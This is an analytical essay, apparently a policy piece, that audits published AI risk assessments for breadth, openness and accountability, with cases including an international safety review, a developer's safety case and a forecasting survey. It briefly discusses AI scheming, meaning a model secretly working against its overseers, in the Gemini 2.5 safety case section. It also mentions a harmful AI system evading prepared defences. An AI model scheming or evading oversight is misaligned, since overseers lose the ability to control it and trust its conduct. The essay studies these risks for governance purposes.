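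| When will general AI arrive? | Mixed, ambiguity and uncertainty | Dates depend on the definition as well as on the pace of progress | Performance on tasks that people agree on in advance |
| What will agents do that nobody has listed? | Ignorance | The Hugging Face incident surprised even a specialist who investigated it | Independent investigations and records that agents cannot alter, which can add to the list but never complete it |

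## Whether published AI risk assessments open up or close down

Governments, AI companies and researchers publish assessments of many of these questions. A reader can check how open an assessment is by asking six things about it. The reader should copy out the passage that supports each answer, or write "no" if there isn't one, so that two people can audit the same document separately and compare their quotations.

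| Question | What would justify a good mark | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors compare alternatives? | They assess at least two courses of action, such as releasing a model, delaying it or restricting who can use it | Breadth |
| Who chose the question? | People with different interests helped to set it | Breadth |
| Did the authors vary the definitions? | They work out the result again under a second reasonable definition or measure | Openness |
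| Do they report dissent with reasons? | Readers learn what the dissenters think and why | Openness |
| Do they tie conclusions to conditions? | They explain what would make a different conclusion better | Openness |
| Who owns the final judgement? | A named person or body has to answer for the decision | Accountability |

The marks for breadth and openness are best kept separate, because a combined score would let a company offset a closed conclusion by inviting more experts. The last question counts towards neither mark, but it is on the list because conditional advice achieves little if nobody has to choose between the conditions. A conclusion with a low mark for openness may still be right, and closing down is sometimes justified.

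### An international review of the evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), is a broad appraisal in the range of people involved. It is the latest edition of a scientific review of AI safety that governments that met at Bletchley, England, in 2023 asked for. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

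The range of subjects is narrower. The British government commissioned the review, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report says in a press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, that the review focuses on risks and ways to reduce them, although the experts acknowledge AI's benefits. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, groups the contents under three questions. A health minister deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic program also needs to know what patients lose while she waits, and she would have to find that outside a review of risks. Governments chose the subject, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

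*International AI Safety Report 2026* neither opens up nor closes down policy choices. Its experts examined safeguards without recommending any policy. According to the report, the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and neither the panel nor the report endorses a particular approach to regulation. This restraint does not open up the choice, because governments must still work out for themselves which option suits which assumptions.

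The restraint makes sense, because people nominated by so many governments would struggle to agree on one policy. But they could give conditional advice without such agreement, and governments would still make the decision. They might report, for example, that compulsory tests before release look best if only a few companies can build dangerous systems, and that monitoring after release matters more if many groups can copy those systems.

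A reader should answer the questions about definitions and dissent separately for each chapter, because a long review may explain one disagreement fully and pass over another. The reader could start with the definition of general-purpose AI, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes from the review as systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can perform a variety of tasks. That definition covers both a small model that anyone can download and the largest model a company runs on its own computers, so a finding about "general-purpose AI" may hold for one and not the other.

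### A developer's safety case

Companies publish assessments in several forms. A system card accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, limitations and often safety test results. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company has said it will take certain measures. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In all three, the company usually assesses a single system and chooses the tests itself.

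In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm when Google used it internally. An AI system schemes when it secretly works against the people in charge of it. Barrett and colleagues examined whether RobotCorp, an invented maker of robots that work beside people, could rely on this case when buying a coding agent based on the same model.

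Google DeepMind's assessment could not show that the model was safe enough for RobotCorp, partly because of how Google DeepMind had limited its claim. The company could assume that its own staff would oversee the model, but it could not assume the same of a customer's staff. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. An agent that caused $50 million of damage would be well below the first limit but five times over the second. The same evidence about the same model can therefore support using it in one company but not in another.

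Judged by the audit, the safety case is narrow. The developer chose the question, and the argument covers one model without comparing its use with any alternative. The safety case is also mostly closed, because it defends one conclusion under one limit on harm. It does better at stating its conditions, because it limits the claim to internal use, and a customer who reads it carefully can see that the claim does not apply to her. Outsiders raised the strongest objections in a separate review.

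A developer that hires outside assessors may still choose the question they study. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, decided what to examine, and in some cases may have been able to block publication of bad results. A reader should check for these powers before treating an assessment as independent.

### A survey that publishes its spread

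Katja Grace and colleagues, by contrast, randomly assigned different wordings of some questions to the AI researchers they surveyed, so they could measure how much the wording mattered. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A newspaper could have reported either figure accurately, but reporting both shows readers that the result depends partly on how the question was worded.

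The survey does well at varying definitions but less well at representing dissent, because a chart of forecasts shows how far apart people are but seldom why. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned specialists recorded many more reasons, but from only 22 people. The survey is also narrow for its size, since everyone in it had published AI research. Nurses, teachers and insurance underwriters might have predicted technical progress less accurately, but they know more about how their own institutions would cope with it.

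| Question | International review | Developer's safety case | Forecasting survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Examines safeguards but ranks no policies | None | None, since it forecasts events |
| Who chose the question | Governments chose the subject and experts the content | The developer | The researchers |
| Definitions | One broad definition of general-purpose AI; check each chapter | One limit on harm | Several wordings |
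| Dissent | Check each chapter | In an outside review | Full spread, few reasons |
| Conditions | No policy advice to attach them to | Internal use only | Forecasts vary with the wording |
| Final judgement | Governments | The developer | Nobody, since no decision follows directly |
| Breadth | Broad in people, narrower in subject | Narrow | Many people, one profession |
| Openness | No policy advice to mark; findings vary by chapter | Mostly closed | Fairly open |

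### What thresholds do well

A supporter of thresholds could object that the audit gives low marks to the documents most likely to change what a company does. Ministers can read conditional advice and do nothing, but a company that has promised to restrict any model that passes a certain test must either do so or publicly break its promise. A threshold set before testing is also harder to change after an inconvenient result. Single ratings have similar advantages, because staff who see "critical" know at once which procedures to follow.

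Other dangerous industries depend on such limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In aviation the regulator sets the limit, so an airline cannot relax it when money is short.

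AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Capabilities are easier to check. A tester can find out in days whether a model solves a set of hacking problems, whereas supporting the aviation figure from experience alone would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Nobody has the records to estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, so a rule based on that probability might never trigger any action.

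Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a risk threshold. In the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed, Meta treated crossing some thresholds as a reason to withhold a model or stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to trigger stronger safeguards. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "threshold" alone which policy a company has adopted.

### Reporting the choices behind a threshold

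A company can keep all these advantages and still explain how it chose the line. The choice matters because a capability test leaves out much of what determines the risk. Suppose a model raises the success rate of a certain cyberattack from 1 to 3 per cent. If 20 groups each attempt the attack once a year, the model adds 0.4 successful attacks a year, and if 200 groups do, it adds 4. Its score on a capability test would be the same in both cases. The test would also miss harms that do not depend on high performance, such as a breach of someone's rights.

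Developers also choose the baseline for an assessment. Many ask how much risk a new model adds, but they variously compare it with human experts, the world before such models existed, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Suppose a company approves any model that is no more than 10 per cent riskier than the one before. If each release added the full 10 per cent, eight could pass, and the eighth would be about 2.1 times (1.1⁸) as risky as the original model. If the company applied the same limit to the increase over the original model, the second release would fail. Ziosi and colleagues warn that competitors who measure themselves against one another can let risk rise in this way across an industry.

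Developers also need to decide how far to trust the test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, to allow for errors in testing, safeguards that fail and abilities that people discover later. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. Suppose a company's threshold is solving 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves 45 per cent. The company could publish this:

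> The model solved 45 per cent of the tasks, below our threshold of 50 per cent. It would have exceeded the threshold if we had allowed a margin of 10 percentage points for better ways of using the model. We tested it working alone, and did not test how much it helps a skilled attacker.

The threshold still produces one decision that outsiders can check. They can also see that the decision depends on the margin, and argue for a different margin.

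Giving the whole system a single rating also requires deciding whether less of one harm can make up for more of another. Some safety engineers accept a higher risk in one place if they have reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. People who regard discrimination as a violation of rights may refuse that trade, like the participant in a mapping exercise who rules out an option on principle. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers usually judge each risk separately and either don't state a rule for combining them or don't have one.

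Risk ratings are more informative when assessors also say how much they know. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range of probabilities where a single figure would be too precise, and judging whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. A high risk may call for action, and also for more research if the knowledge is weak. They propose a standard report card for this information, but say that researchers still need to test whether it helps. The European code leaves the format open, so a company can comply with either a word such as "moderate" or a full probability distribution.

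### Adding harms that nobody has listed

An assessor cannot vary the definition of a harm, or report dissent about it, until somebody has thought of that harm. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose an exercise, with separate story-writers and underwriters, meant to identify more harms. The organisers would publish every story with the combined estimates, and run further rounds for as long as the next story seemed worth producing.

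For each story, the expected yearly loss is *λξ*, where *λ* is how often the event happens per year and *ξ* is the average cost when it does. Let *π* be the probability that an analyst would have thought of the event without the exercise. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − *π*)*λξ*. Suppose an event happens once in 200 years and costs £10 billion. The expected loss is £50 million a year, and an analyst with a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the event unprompted would miss £40 million a year on average.

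This result depends on using the underwriters' estimates as the benchmark. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in those estimates, but in that part of the model they assume the errors cancel out on average. Elsewhere they find that if underwriters are too anxious, an exaggerated story could push a regulator into an unjustified ban. They expect independent underwriters to be sceptical of such stories, which is plausible but untested.

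The exercise would improve an assessment's breadth more than its openness. Suppose one underwriter expects the £10 billion event once in 50 years and another expects it once in 1,000 years. Their estimates of the yearly loss are £200 million and £10 million, which average £105 million. If a safeguard costs £60 million a year, it is worth buying on the average estimate but not on the second underwriter's, and a reader who sees only the average will not learn this. Publishing each estimate with its reasons would show the disagreement and take little extra work.

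Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, because an AI system trying to cause harm might avoid the methods people had prepared for, and because criminals could learn from the stories. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with openness, since readers could not check whether the hidden stories were sensible.

Nobody has reported trying the whole process on AI. Its main precedent is the American terrorism exercise. A recent version described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of caesium. But the officials asked mainly about losses, so the exercise is weak evidence that underwriters could also estimate how often such events will happen.

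### Comparing ways to release a model

None of the three documents in the audit compares different courses of action. Established methods exist for doing this, but Ziosi and colleagues say that the suitability of several of them for the most advanced AI is largely untested. These include multicriteria decision analysis, which is closely related to multicriteria mapping, and robust decision making.

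Their own paper lists problems and deliberately offers no solutions. It classifies each problem as a disagreement among researchers, a conflict between AI practice and established risk management, or a failure to do what people agree should be done, and it identifies who should work on it. This classification would not directly change any mark in the audit, but it could prevent wasted effort, since more research will not help where companies already know what to do. One of the problems is how to present estimates without encouraging "premature closure around simplified risk scores", which is close to Stirling's concern. However, to keep its scope manageable, the paper does not treat communication, consultation and reporting as separate topics, and much of the difference between open and closed advice arises there.

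A mapping exercise on releasing AI models would be straightforward to design. The team could ask how a company should release a powerful new model and offer five core options: publish the weights, sell access to anyone, sell access only to vetted customers, use the model only inside the company, or delay release. It could interview security officials, university researchers, small software firms and managers of hospitals shut down by cyberattacks. The results would include alternatives, dissent and conditions, so they would score well on most of the audit.

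Time would be the main difficulty, since the company may have a newer model before the team finishes. To reduce this problem, the team could ask about a class of models instead of a single one, and repeat only the scores that new test results affect. A participant who objects to publishing weights because they can't be withdrawn afterwards will probably still object next year.

### What the person who decides understands

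Even a broad and open assessment is of little use if the person who approves it does not understand it. Companies now produce safety documents quickly and increasingly with AI, so a document can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the argument well. Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why she is choosing it over the alternatives. If she has chosen the wrong question, understanding everything else cannot justify her decision.

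The chief executive would write a statement separating what she can explain from what she accepts on others' authority, giving her reasons for trusting them. She would also list what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. She may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters, but she does need to know whether it could have missed the main danger. Reviewers would check whether the argument holds together only because someone left out awkward facts, and whether "dissenting expert views" are "represented or smoothed away".

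Of the three proposals, this one would most improve the marks on who owns the final judgement, and it would also improve those for alternatives and dissent. It would not necessarily bring in people from outside the company, so an assessment could pass every test of understanding and still be narrow.

A team of four tried part of the method over 12 weeks by playing roles in the RobotCorp story. They began by asking whether the firm should use the coding agent generally. After finding serious objections they could not answer, they limited the agent to product development and added controls. Eventually they replaced the decision to deploy it with a less critical one, whether to invest in more controls and evidence. It is a good sign that the method led them to change the question as well as the answer. Writing the personal statements also led team members to admit gaps in their understanding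 of an analysis they had worked on themselves.

The trial involved no real company, deadline or money, and the method's inventor supported the team. The team devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case but did not run them. In a large company, the chief executive would also rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that trusting such a chain is justified.

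Outsiders know least about a company's decisions to use its own models internally. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that some researchers suspect they have hardly any formal rules for approving such use. A personal statement would be useful at that stage, even if only a regulator could read it, because it would identify who approved the system and which risks that person had not understood.
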